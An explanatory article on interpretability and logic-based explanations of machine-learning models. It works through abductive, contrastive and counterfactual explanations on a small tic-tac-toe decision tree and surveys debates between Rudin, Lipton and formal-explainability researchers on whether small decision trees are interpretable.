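# Formal and heuristic explanations of machine-learning models, and what makes a model interpretable

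## What people mean by an interpretable model

In machine learning, an interpretable model is one that a person can supposedly understand just by reading it, though the term has no agreed definition. The usual examples are small decision trees, which sort a case by testing a few facts about it in turn, and short lists of if-then rules. The opposite is a black box, a model whose calculations are too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owner keeps them secret. Leo Breiman, one of the statisticians behind the CART method for growing trees, wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes the line to dispute it. The paper belongs to formal explainability, a field that uses logic to prove statements about what a model will predict. Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors have written much of that literature.

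Suppose a clinician runs a patient's record through a small decision tree, which reaches a diagnosis after five tests. The clinician takes the five results as the reason for the diagnosis. But suppose two of them are enough, so that any patient with those two results gets the same diagnosis whatever the other three tests show. Then three of the five results are unnecessary to the explanation, and the tree doesn't show which three. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, worry that such unneeded conditions could keep a physician from focusing on the symptoms that matter. A defender of trees can reply that the clinician read the tree correctly, since the five results do lead to the diagnosis. Both sides are right about the tree but disagree about what a reader should be able to learn from it.

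*On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) analyses a published decision tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, a type of meningitis, without invasive procedures. On one path, vomiting is the patient's only symptom. With the other answers unchanged, the tree predicts the disease whether or not the patient is vomiting, so it can diagnose the disease in people with no symptoms. The paper suggests unbalanced training data, a faulty learning program or missing features as possible causes. Anyone could have read this tree, but a reader following that path would probably have missed the problem because the path includes a symptom.

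### Vocabulary and a running example

A *classifier* is a function κ that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The description gives a value for each *feature*, an input variable such as age or "vomiting, yes or no" with its own range of allowed values. The *feature space*, which is the domain of κ, is the set of all possible assignments of values to the features, including combinations that never appeared in the training data and some that perhaps never could. An *instance* is a pair (v, c), where v is one complete assignment and c = κ(v) is the class that the classifier predicts for it.

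A *decision tree* starts with a test at the root. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the predicted class. An instance's *tree path* is the sequence of tests from the root to the leaf it reaches.

A *rule list* (or decision list) is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default at the end. The first rule whose condition holds determines the predicted class. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. Its three rules, in order, predict arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and if the person has more than three prior offences. The default is "no arrest". To see why someone got the default, a reader has to check that none of the three conditions holds.

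The rules in a *rule set* (or decision set) have no order, so each can be read by itself. However, two rules with different classes may apply to the same case, or no rule may apply, and either way the rule set does not define a classifier.

The example that will run through the following sections is a tree that Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, learned from a standard tic-tac-toe dataset. It comes from researchers who advocate interpretable models, so nobody built it to make trees look bad. Their algorithm searches for the tree d that minimises

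R(d) = ℓ(d) + λH,

where ℓ(d) is the fraction of training cases that the tree gets wrong, H is its number of leaves and λ is the price of a leaf. With λ = 0.01, a further leaf has to buy at least one percentage point of training accuracy. "Optimal sparse" means optimal for this mixture of accuracy and size.

The tree has eight leaves and uses five yes/no features, each recording whether the X player holds a certain square: the centre (x1), top left (x2), bottom right (x3), bottom left (x4) or top right (x5). The feature space therefore has 2⁵ = 32 points, each matching exactly one of the tree's eight paths.

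| Tests along the path | Class | Points covered, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| x1=1 | 1 | 16 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=0 | 0 | 4 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | 1 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=1 | 1 | 4 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | 2 |

On the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), X holds the bottom-right and top-right corners and none of the other three squares. A reader with no training can classify this board in a few seconds by following the tree from its root. The root tests the centre, which X does not hold, so the reader moves to the top-left corner. X does not hold that either, so the next test is the bottom-right corner, which X does hold. The reader then checks the bottom-left corner, which X does not hold, and the top-right corner, which X does, and reaches class 1.

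This path tests all five features and covers exactly one point, so using it as an explanation just restates the whole instance. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet* that x3=1 and x5=1 are enough to fix class 1. That is two features out of five, the same proportion as in the clinician's case. Formal researchers call such a pair an abductive explanation.

### Several ideas under one word

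Whether the tic-tac-toe tree is interpretable depends on which of several meanings the speaker has in mind. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2018) is the best-known attempt to distinguish them. Lipton thinks that many papers call their models interpretable without saying what they mean.

In the strictest sense he considers, a model is interpretable if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation from input to prediction in reasonable time. He calls this *simulatability*. For trees, it depends on both the size of the model and the work needed for one prediction, which can be very different. The tic-tac-toe tree is small on both counts, with seven tests in all and at most five for any one board. A full tree twenty levels deep has about a million leaves, but one prediction from it takes only twenty tests. A person could easily follow a path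 through that tree and know almost nothing about the rest. This matters for the dispute because a path does not show which of its tests were needed. To find out whether x1 made a difference on the board above, the reader has to look at branches that the board never reached.

A model can also be understandable part by part, which Lipton calls *decomposability*. Each test in a tree might have a plain meaning, such as "X holds the centre" or "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features are not decomposable, however small they are. Even features with plain labels can be misread. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

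*Algorithmic transparency*, finally, concerns the program that learned the model. One may be able to prove that training settles on a unique solution, as with linear models, and trust the procedure for that reason. Tree learners also differ in what they guarantee, even if their trees look equally readable. CART grows a tree from the top down and never revisits a split, so a poor choice near the root stays there, whereas the algorithm of Hu and colleagues can prove that no other tree scores better on their objective.

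Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree or a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person or present it in terms that the person can understand. On this definition, whether a tree is interpretable depends partly on the people reading it, so it is a question for experiments. They complain that researchers tend to pick a class of models, call it interpretable and then optimise within that class, assuming they will know interpretability when they see it. They don't dismiss the practice entirely, because it at least relies on human judgement, but it gives no way to compare two models that are both supposed to be interpretable.

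Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability because what counts as interpretable depends on the domain. She writes that an interpretable model usually obeys some constraint on its form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. For example, the model might be required never to predict lower risk as a certain variable rises. For data in tables, the constraint is often sparsity, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity in pixels is meaningless for images, so there she wants the model to work by comparing parts of a picture with typical examples. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) builds on her work and ties the degree of interpretability to how well a given person can understand the decision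 process from the model alone, so two competent judges may disagree about the same decision tree.

### Rudin's case for simple models

This vagueness matters mainly because people want to use interpretability to decide which models to adopt. Rudin, for example, argues that for decisions such as bail, parole and medical diagnosis, institutions should stop using black boxes with explanations attached and use models that people can read.

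Her argument depends on the claim that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. She reports that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. The three-rule list described earlier uses only age, prior offences and, for one rule, sex, yet the two have similar false-positive and false-negative rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant improvements. If that is typical, the usual comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out the main benefit of an interpretable model.

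The drawbacks of a black box are hard to justify if it is no more accurate than a readable model. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A readable model would let them see the omission and adjust for it. Defendants also have little chance of noticing data-entry errors in a black box's inputs. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item surveys contain at least one error (about 73% if the errors are independent). Rudin also thinks a separate explanation of the black box doesn't help, because any such explanation must be wrong somewhere.

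She also offers a reason why accurate simple models should be common. Finite data usually leave a large set of models that are about equally accurate but differ in form, which she calls the *Rashomon set*, and a large and varied set of this kind probably contains a simple one. She therefore shifts the burden of proof to people who want to use black boxes. She suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well, and a weaker rule that anyone introducing a black box must report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is blunter, and doubts that any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

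The proposed rules seem hard to object to, because they apply only where a readable model has already matched the black box or, in the weaker version, require only that someone try to build one. The claim that such models nearly always exist has less support. Rudin presents the Rashomon argument as a suspicion, and when she says she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, her evidence is her own experience, though that is extensive. By her account, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it, so the comparison with COMPAS is evidence against secrecy at least as much as against complexity. She also acknowledges that good simple models are difficult to build, because they take expertise and finding an optimal one is a hard computational problem. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from her group,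 still listed computing optimal decision trees faster as an open challenge.

Rudin grants in an appendix that a model can run to several pages and still give each person a very short explanation. A bank's rule set might contain hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, but an applicant with a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades needs to hear only that reason, which is enough for a refusal whatever else is in the file. The length of a model is therefore distinct from the length of an explanation, and a small model does not guarantee a short explanation.

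### Three yardsticks

Because interpretability has so many meanings, the two sides mostly argue over what they can measure. The formal researchers measure the length of explanations. Izza and colleagues grant that interpretability is subjective, and measure it by how succinct the information a model provides to explain a prediction is. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev turn this into a more precise test of what they call comprehensibility. A model passes if a person can find, by inspection and without software, a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction but would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

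That test is demanding, and Lipton and Rudin never proposed it. A tree may fail it and still let a person step through it from root to leaf. But failure weakens the argument for recommending trees because their paths make short explanations, which Izza and colleagues take to be the common justification.

Interpretability can also be measured by how much computation it takes to answer a question about the model, such as which features settled a prediction or what would have to change to reverse it. Simple models differ by this measure. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report fast algorithms for finding one irreducible explanation from a decision tree, while for rule lists the same task is hard in theory but manageable in practice. They still see good reason to use both kinds of model because software can explain them efficiently, but they reject the idea that reading the model is enough to explain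 its predictions.

The remaining measure of interpretability, proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, is human performance. Ideally, experts do their real job with the model's help, and the experimenter checks whether they do it better. A cheaper version gives ordinary people an explanation and an input and asks them to predict the model's output, or to say what would have to change for the output to be different. Length and the amount of computation are only proxies, and they are most useful once someone has checked them against human performance. Such checks matter for formal work too. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev write that most people could not find the pair x3 and x5 by inspecting the tic-tac-toe tree. They present this as apparent from the example, but only an experiment with readers can test it.

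## Which features settle a prediction

Only one pair of values, x3=1 and x5=1, settles the tic-tac-toe tree's prediction on the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). Several pairs settle the prediction on (0, 1, 1, 1, 1), where X holds all four corners but not the centre, so that board illustrates the formal definitions better.

The tree reaches class 1 on this board after three tests: x1=0, x2=1 and x4=1. To check which of them it needed, it helps to replace the tree with an equivalent condition. Its eight paths together predict class 1 exactly when

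x1 = 1, or else (x2 = 1 or x3 = 1) and (x4 = 1 or x5 = 1).

The top-left and bottom-right corners (x2 and x3) lie on one diagonal of the board, and the bottom-left and top-right corners (x4 and x5) lie on the other. So the tree predicts class 1 if X holds the centre, or if it holds at least one corner on each diagonal.

### Sufficient sets and abductive explanations

Number the features from 1 to m and call the set of all of them F. A set S ⊆ F is a *sufficient set* for an instance (v, c) if every point of the feature space that agrees with v on S gets the class c:

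∀x: [xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S] → κ(x) = c.

Sufficient sets, also called weak abductive explanations, are easy to find. The full feature set F is always one, since only v agrees with v on every feature. The features tested on an instance's tree path also form one, since any point that agrees with the instance on those features reaches the same leaf. On the four-corner board, the path gives {1, 2, 4}. The definition allows sufficient sets to include unnecessary features.

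An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set with nothing to spare:

S is sufficient, and ∀S′ ⊊ S: S′ is not sufficient.

The path's set fails this condition because feature 1 is redundant. The class would still be 1 if X also held the centre. Features 2 and 4 are both needed. Fixing only x2=1 allows the board (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), where X has no corner on the other diagonal and the tree predicts class 0. Fixing only x4=1 allows (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which also gets class 0.

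So {2, 4} is an abductive explanation, but so is every other pair with one corner from each diagonal: {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. The prediction has four explanations because of the function the tree computes, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over another. The tree never tests either square in {3, 5} on its way to the prediction. Izza and colleagues think this pair offers little insight into why boards on that path get class 1, and they look only for explanations that use squares tested on the path, which leaves {2, 4}. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain the path, but it makes the explanation depend on the layout of the tree. If a tree for the same function tested bottom right and top right first, the explanation would be {3, 5} instead.

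An explanation that cannot be reduced is not necessarily short. If X holds the centre and all four corners, the abductive explanations are {1} and the same four pairs as before. None of the pairs can lose a feature, yet each is twice as long as it needs to be. A *smallest abductive explanation* is a sufficient set S that no other sufficient set beats on length:

S is sufficient, and ∀T ⊆ F: if T is sufficient, then |S| ≤ |T|.

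Only {1} qualifies on the full board, but all four pairs qualify on the four-corner board. Most of the formal literature uses explanations that cannot be reduced, because they are easier to find.

All these definitions fix each chosen feature at a single value, which suits yes/no features better than numbers. Izza and colleagues discuss a published recidivism tree and a 25-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes. Age and prior offences are enough for the tree's prediction. Read literally, this guarantees the prediction only for people aged exactly 25 with exactly two prior offences. Taking the conditions on the same two features from the tree path gives a much more informative rule, which covers everyone up to 25 with two or three prior offences. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls explanations *inflated* when they replace single values with sets of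 values. He also extends the definitions to models that predict a number. Such a model has no class to preserve, so he replaces κ(x) = c with |ρ(x) − ρ(v)| ≤ δ, where ρ is the model's output and δ is the largest change to be ignored.

According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022), two teams, one of which includes Marques-Silva, arrived at abductive explanations independently. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Andy Shih, Arthur Choi and Adnan Darwiche, 2018) started from Boolean logic and called them "PI-explanations", after prime implicants. A *prime implicant* of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, but would not if any one of them were removed. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) started from abduction,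 the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. Here the observation is the predicted class, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the background theory is a logical description of the classifier. *On the Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, 2020) uses the name "sufficient reason". For Boolean classifiers, all these names refer to the same explanations. However, work on abduction usually looks for the smallest set of hypotheses, while a prime implicant can be longer as long as none of its conditions can be removed.

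### Finding an explanation by deletion

The standard algorithm for finding an abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value and frees them one at a time. After freeing a feature, it looks for a point that matches the instance on every feature still fixed but gets a different class. If no such point exists, the feature stays free. If one does, the algorithm fixes the feature again. It stops after trying each feature once.

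For a tree, the search for such a point comes down to the leaves that have another class. The running tree has three paths to class 0:

- x1=0, x2=0, x3=0
- x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=0
- x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=0

At each step the algorithm checks whether some choice of values for the free features leads down one of these paths. It runs as follows on the four-corner board, in the order 1 to 5.

| Feature tried | Features still fixed | A board with class 0 | Result |
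|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2, 3, 4, 5} | none | 1 stays free |
| 2 | {3, 4, 5} | none | 2 stays free |
| 3 | {4, 5} | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 goes back |
| 4 | {3, 5} | none | 4 stays free |
| 5 | {3} | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 5 goes back |

The result is {3, 5}. In the order 5 to 1, the algorithm frees top right, has to keep bottom left, frees bottom right, has to keep top left and frees the centre, which gives {2, 4}. Features early in the order are more likely to drop out, because many others are still fixed and can settle the prediction without them. Someone who prefers an explanation that uses certain features can therefore put those last.

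The algorithm needs only one pass over the features because sufficiency is *monotone*. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, since fewer points then have to get the right class. It follows that no subset of an insufficient set can be sufficient. The algorithm kept feature 3 fixed because {4, 5} was insufficient. It has since freed feature 4, so trying to free feature 3 again would mean testing {5}, which is a subset of {4, 5} and so must also be insufficient.

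Monotonicity also shows that the result is irreducible. Every proper subset of {3, 5} is contained in {3} or {5}, and both of those failed the test, so no proper subset can pass. Five tests are therefore enough for a feature set with 32 subsets. In general, m features need m tests, though the difficulty of each test depends heavily on the kind of model.

One pass does not guarantee a smallest explanation. On the board where X holds all five squares, an algorithm that tests the squares in order from 1 to 5 frees the centre first, because the corners are enough without it, and ends at {3, 5}. In the reverse order, it ends at {1}. A user would see nothing in the first run to indicate that a shorter explanation exists.

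### Contrastive explanations and their link to abductive ones

An abductive explanation answers the question of why the model made this prediction. Someone who dislikes the prediction may be more interested in what would have to be different. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features Y that can be changed so that the class changes while all the others stay as they are, and that contains no smaller set with the same property:

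∃x: [xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y] ∧ κ(x) ≠ c, and no Y′ ⊊ Y satisfies this condition.

Izza and colleagues show that each contrastive explanation in a decision tree corresponds to one path to a leaf with another class. The four-corner board fails the tests on x2 and x3 along the first path to class 0, the tests on x2, x4 and x5 along the second, and the tests on x4 and x5 along the third. These paths give the sets {2, 3}, {2, 4, 5} and {4, 5}. The second set is not minimal because it contains {4, 5}, so the contrastive explanations are {2, 3} and {4, 5}. The prediction can change from class 1 only if X loses both corners on one of the diagonals.

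The abductive explanations {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5} each contain one feature from each of the contrastive explanations {2, 3} and {4, 5}. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in it, and is minimal if removing any element would break this property. In general, an instance's abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska, Nicholas Asher and Marques-Silva proved this for classifiers in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's much older work on diagnosis, which relates sets of components that cannot all be working to sets of faults that would explain a system's behaviour.

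The proof uses only the two definitions. Suppose an abductive explanation S and a contrastive explanation Y had no feature in common. Then one could change the class by altering only the features in Y, leaving those in S fixed. But S is sufficient, so the class cannot change while the features in S keep their values. Therefore S shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation.

Any set H that hits every contrastive explanation is sufficient. If it were not, some point would agree with the instance on H but have another class. The features on which the two differ would be enough to change the class, so they would contain a contrastive explanation. None of these features is in H, which contradicts the assumption that H hits every contrastive explanation. So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets, and the smallest ones under inclusion also coincide. The argument for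 the other direction is the same with the roles exchanged.

Researchers use the duality mainly to list all the explanations of a prediction. The software keeps one list of abductive explanations and one of contrastive explanations. It picks a set of features that contains no listed abductive explanation and shares a feature with every listed contrastive explanation. If the set is sufficient, deletion shrinks it to a new abductive explanation. If it isn't, changing the features outside it can change the class, and deletion shrinks those features to a new contrastive explanation. Suppose that the lists for the four-corner board contain only {3, 5} and {4, 5}. The set {1, 2, 4} meets both conditions, is sufficient, and shrinks to {2, 4}. Once no set meets both conditions, both lists are complete. According to Marques-Silva, for most kinds of model this requires only small changes to MARCO, an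 existing algorithm for analysing contradictory sets of constraints.

That reuse is possible because an explanation problem can be stated as a contradiction. The instance's feature values are treated as constraints that can be dropped, and the classifier is required to give some class other than c. These constraints cannot all hold together. An abductive explanation is a minimal group of feature values that conflicts with this requirement, meaning that dropping any one of them removes the conflict. A contrastive explanation is a minimal group of feature values whose removal makes the remaining constraints consistent.

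The two lists can differ greatly in length. The four-corner board has two contrastive explanations, its diagonals, and four abductive ones. If a model required at least one feature from each of ten separate pairs, an instance with all twenty features present would have ten contrastive explanations, few enough for a person to read, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abductive ones, more than almost anyone would want to read.

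An incomplete list of abductive explanations can also lead to wrong contrastive ones. In their analysis of the four-corner board, Izza and colleagues list only {2, 4} and {3, 5} as abductive explanations. The minimal hitting sets of those two are {2, 3}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}, which they report as the contrastive explanations, but two of these are wrong. If X loses top left and top right, it still has a corner on each diagonal and the tree still predicts class 1, so {2, 5} is not contrastive, and {3, 4} fails for the same reason. This mistake is easy to make even on a tree with five features, but it does not affect their theorem.

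Complete lists also show how a single feature bears on a prediction. Marques-Silva calls a feature *relevant* if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation and *necessary* if it occurs in all of them. On the four-corner board, every corner is relevant, none is necessary, and the centre is irrelevant. On the earlier board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), features 3 and 5 are necessary. By the duality, a necessary feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, so changing either x3 or x5 on that board gives class 0.

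### Changes that are guaranteed to work

A contrastive explanation establishes only that a change of class is possible. It identifies the features to change but not their new values, which matters if the feature is income and only some incomes would change the class. It also assumes that all other features keep their values. On the four-corner board, the class changes to 0 if X loses the top-left and bottom-right corners, but it stays 1 if X also takes the centre.

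Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define an explanation that guarantees the change. It has three parts: a set of features γ to change, a *witness* y that supplies their new values, and a *support* δ, which is a set of other features that have to keep their old ones. The witness differs from the instance v only on γ. The guarantee is that

∀x: [xᵢ = yᵢ for all i ∈ γ, and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ δ] → κ(x) ≠ c.

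Features outside both γ and δ can take any value. As in the other definitions, no smaller subset of γ may satisfy the same condition.

Their example has three yes/no features and predicts class 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, or when x3 is 1. The instance (1, 0, 0) gets class 0. Its only abductive explanation is {2, 3}, and its contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, which lead to different guarantees. Changing x2 to 1 produces class 1 only if x1 stays at 1, whatever the value of x3, so its support is {1}. Changing x3 to 1 produces class 1 whatever the values of the other two features, so its support is empty. Someone who can't be sure of keeping x1 at 1 therefore has good reason to change x3 instead, but this can't be seen from the contrastive explanations alone. Similarly, on the four-corner board, removing X from the top left and bottom right guarantees class 0 with support {1}, because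 the centre has to stay as it is but the other diagonal no longer matters.

The paper proves that the irreducible choices of γ are exactly the contrastive explanations, so the new definition does not produce new sets of features to change. The proof is easy because, given a contrastive explanation, one can always put every other feature into the support. The guarantee then covers only the witness, so a guaranteed counterfactual is more useful than a contrastive explanation only to the extent that its support is small.

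To keep the support small, the algorithm first finds a contrastive explanation and a witness for it, and then finds an abductive explanation of the witness's class. The unchanged features in this abductive explanation become the support. The abductive explanation always contains every changed feature. If it left one out, that feature could return to its original value without affecting the new class, so a smaller change would have been enough. The algorithm can therefore skip the changed features in its second pass and try to free only the others.

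This is weaker than the standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis and counts "if A were the case, B would be" as true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A does. Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini (2023) applied this account to classifiers, measuring the distance between points by the number of features that differ. In the three-feature example, the nearest points with class 1 are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so the full counterfactual is "if x2 or x3 were 1, the class would be 1". Ignatiev and colleagues give up this completeness because it requires finding every nearest point. When they tried to do that for 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many small trees, the computation hit a five-minute limit in 428 cases. One of the completed cases had 17,697 nearest points. Their own method finished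 every time, with a median running time of half a second.

The more practical comparison is with *point-based* methods, which search for a single input that the model puts in a different class. The version of DiCE used in the experiment samples random points and then tries to undo unnecessary changes. Growing Spheres samples in widening layers around the instance. A method by Sandra Wachter and co-authors minimises a distance to the instance while pushing the prediction towards the desired class. The researchers trained a tree ensemble and a small neural network on each of 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features. They checked every returned point against the model and counted only those that got a different class.

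| Model | Point-based method | Mean features changed | Mean for the formal method on the same cases | Cases where the formal method changed no more features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | DiCE | 2.31 | 1.97 | 87.2% |
| Tree ensembles | Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 1.97 | 95.3% |
| Tree ensembles | Wachter | 20.59 | 1.97 | 100% |
| Neural networks | DiCE | 2.08 | 2.06 | 79.9% |
| Neural networks | Growing Spheres | 9.84 | 1.88 | 97.2% |
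| Neural networks | Wachter | 20.12 | 1.98 | 99.7% |

The Wachter rows look very bad for that method, but they mean little because it minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. Ignatiev and colleagues say that the results are not a general ranking. DiCE is a stronger competitor. It changes about as many features as the formal method on the neural networks, and it is faster on the tree ensembles, with a mean of 0.48 seconds against 2.10. On one dataset, promoters, the formal method matched or beat DiCE's number of changes for only 18.9% of the network's predictions. The reason is again that an irreducible set is not always the smallest. Deletion finds a set of changes from which nothing can be removed, but DiCE sometimes finds a different, smaller set.

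One could also compute an abductive explanation for DiCE's point, which gives a similar guarantee over a region. The researchers tried this and got regions about as large as those from their own method. But for 22.6% of DiCE's points on the tree ensembles, the abductive explanation left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed. By the argument above, a person following DiCE's advice in those cases would have made an unnecessary change.

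How much the formal guarantee adds to a single verified point depends on the model. For tree ensembles, 58.3% of features were free on average, and only 0.2% of the guarantees covered only the witness. The first figure slightly overstates the method's success, because the ensembles never use some of the free features. The promoters ensemble, for example, uses only one of its 58 features, so the other 57 are automatically free. Among features the ensembles use, the average is 48.9%. For the neural networks, only 17.4% of features were free, and 21.8% of the guarantees covered only the witness. Many of those witnesses lay very close to the boundary between classes, where almost any further change could undo the prediction. Choosing witnesses further from the boundary raised the share of free features to 22.2%, but 11.8% of the guarantees still covered only the witness.

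## Are small decision trees interpretable?

Izza and colleagues argue that even small decision trees are not interpretable, if a model is interpretable only when the explanations of its predictions are short. They take the explanation of a tree's prediction to be the path that the instance follows. Paths often contain redundant features, which can be dropped because the remaining features are sufficient for the prediction. Some paths contain far more redundant features than needed ones.

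The conclusion holds only if interpretability is equated with short explanations, but whether paths contain redundant features is a question of fact. It makes sense to settle that question before asking how much the redundancy matters.

### An audit of the tic-tac-toe tree

The table below lists the eight paths of the running tree, with the tests on each path that are enough to fix the class.

| Tests along the path | Class | Enough to fix the class | Path length | Features needed |
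|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1=1 | 1 | x1=1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=0 | 0 | x1=0, x2=0, x3=0 | 3 | 3 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=1 | 1 | x2=1, x4=1 | 3 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=1 | 1 | x3=1, x4=1 | 4 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | x2=1, x5=1 | 4 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | x3=1, x5=1 | 5 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | x1=0, x4=0, x5=0 | 4 | 3 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=0 | 0 | x1=0, x4=0, x5=0 | 5 | 3 |

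Six of the eight paths have at least one redundant feature. These six cover 12 of the 32 boards, and between 25% and 60% of the tests on each path are redundant. The centre is redundant on every path that continues after testing it and ends in class 1. This makes sense because not holding the centre is hardly a reason for class 1.

The path with the most unnecessary tests is the one for the board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), where the tree tests all five squares although x3=1 and x5=1 are enough to determine the prediction. One can confirm this by fixing those two values, trying every combination of the other three, and checking that the prediction stays the same.

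| x1 | x2 | x4 | Path that the board follows | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x1=0, x2=1, x4=1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | x1=1 (four boards) | 1 |

All eight boards get class 1, so {3, 5} is sufficient. Neither feature can be dropped, because (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) both get class 0. The pair is also more informative than the path because it covers eight boards instead of one. Dropping a yes/no condition doubles the number of boards covered.

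For this tree, a reader can find exactly the right features on all eight paths by keeping the tests that found an X when the class is 1 and the tests that found none when it is 0. This shortcut works because adding an X never changes the tree's prediction from class 1 to class 0. A tic-tac-toe player might guess this, but the drawing of the tree does not show it, and many trees lack the property. Even for trees that have it, the shortcut guarantees only a sufficient set, which may include unnecessary features. So the claim in *No silver bullet* that most people could not find {3, 5} by inspection may be too pessimistic about this tree and right about others.

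### How bad it can get

A path can be longer than the explanation it contains by any factor. Izza and colleagues prove this with the function

f(x1, …, xm) = x1 ∨ x2 ∨ … ∨ xm,

which gives class 1 when at least one of m yes/no features is 1. Take any tree that computes this function exactly and follow the input in which every feature is 0. Its path has to test all m features. If it left one out, that feature could be 1 and the tree would still predict class 0, which would be wrong.

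Let j be the feature whose first test comes last on this path, and consider the input in which only xj is 1. This input matches the all-zero input on every other feature, so it follows the same path up to the first test of xj. By then it has been tested on all m features. But xj=1 guarantees class 1 by itself, so the other m − 1 features are redundant. This holds regardless of the order of the tests or the size of the tree. Even the smallest exact tree for this function, which has m tests and m + 1 leaves, contains such a path.

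How often an input takes the long path depends on the data. If all 2ᵐ inputs are equally common, half of them reach a leaf after one test, and the average path in the smallest tree has 2 − 2¹⁻ᵐ tests, which is less than two. But if the features are rare symptoms and each patient has exactly one, with each symptom equally likely, the average path has (m + 1)/2 tests, even though testing only for the symptom the patient has would be enough.

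Some trees have no redundancy. Izza and colleagues show that these are exactly the trees in which the tests on every path form a prime implicant of the class at its end. This means that each class can be described by a list of alternative conditions that never overlap and from which nothing can be removed. They argue that a learner is very unlikely to produce such a tree in practice.

The reason is easy to see for two classes and yes/no features. Suppose one answer to a test leads straight to a leaf with class 1 and the other leads to more tests. If any leaf below those further tests also has class 1, the original test is redundant on the path to that leaf, because both answers end in class 1. Otherwise, all those leaves have class 0 and the further tests are unnecessary. So in a tree without redundancy, every leaf must have another leaf beside it. The tic-tac-toe tree breaks this rule at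 its root. Even a tree for "x1 and x2" breaks it. If the tree predicts class 0 when x1=0 and tests x2 otherwise, an input with x1=1 and x2=0 follows a path with two tests, although x2=0 alone guarantees class 0.

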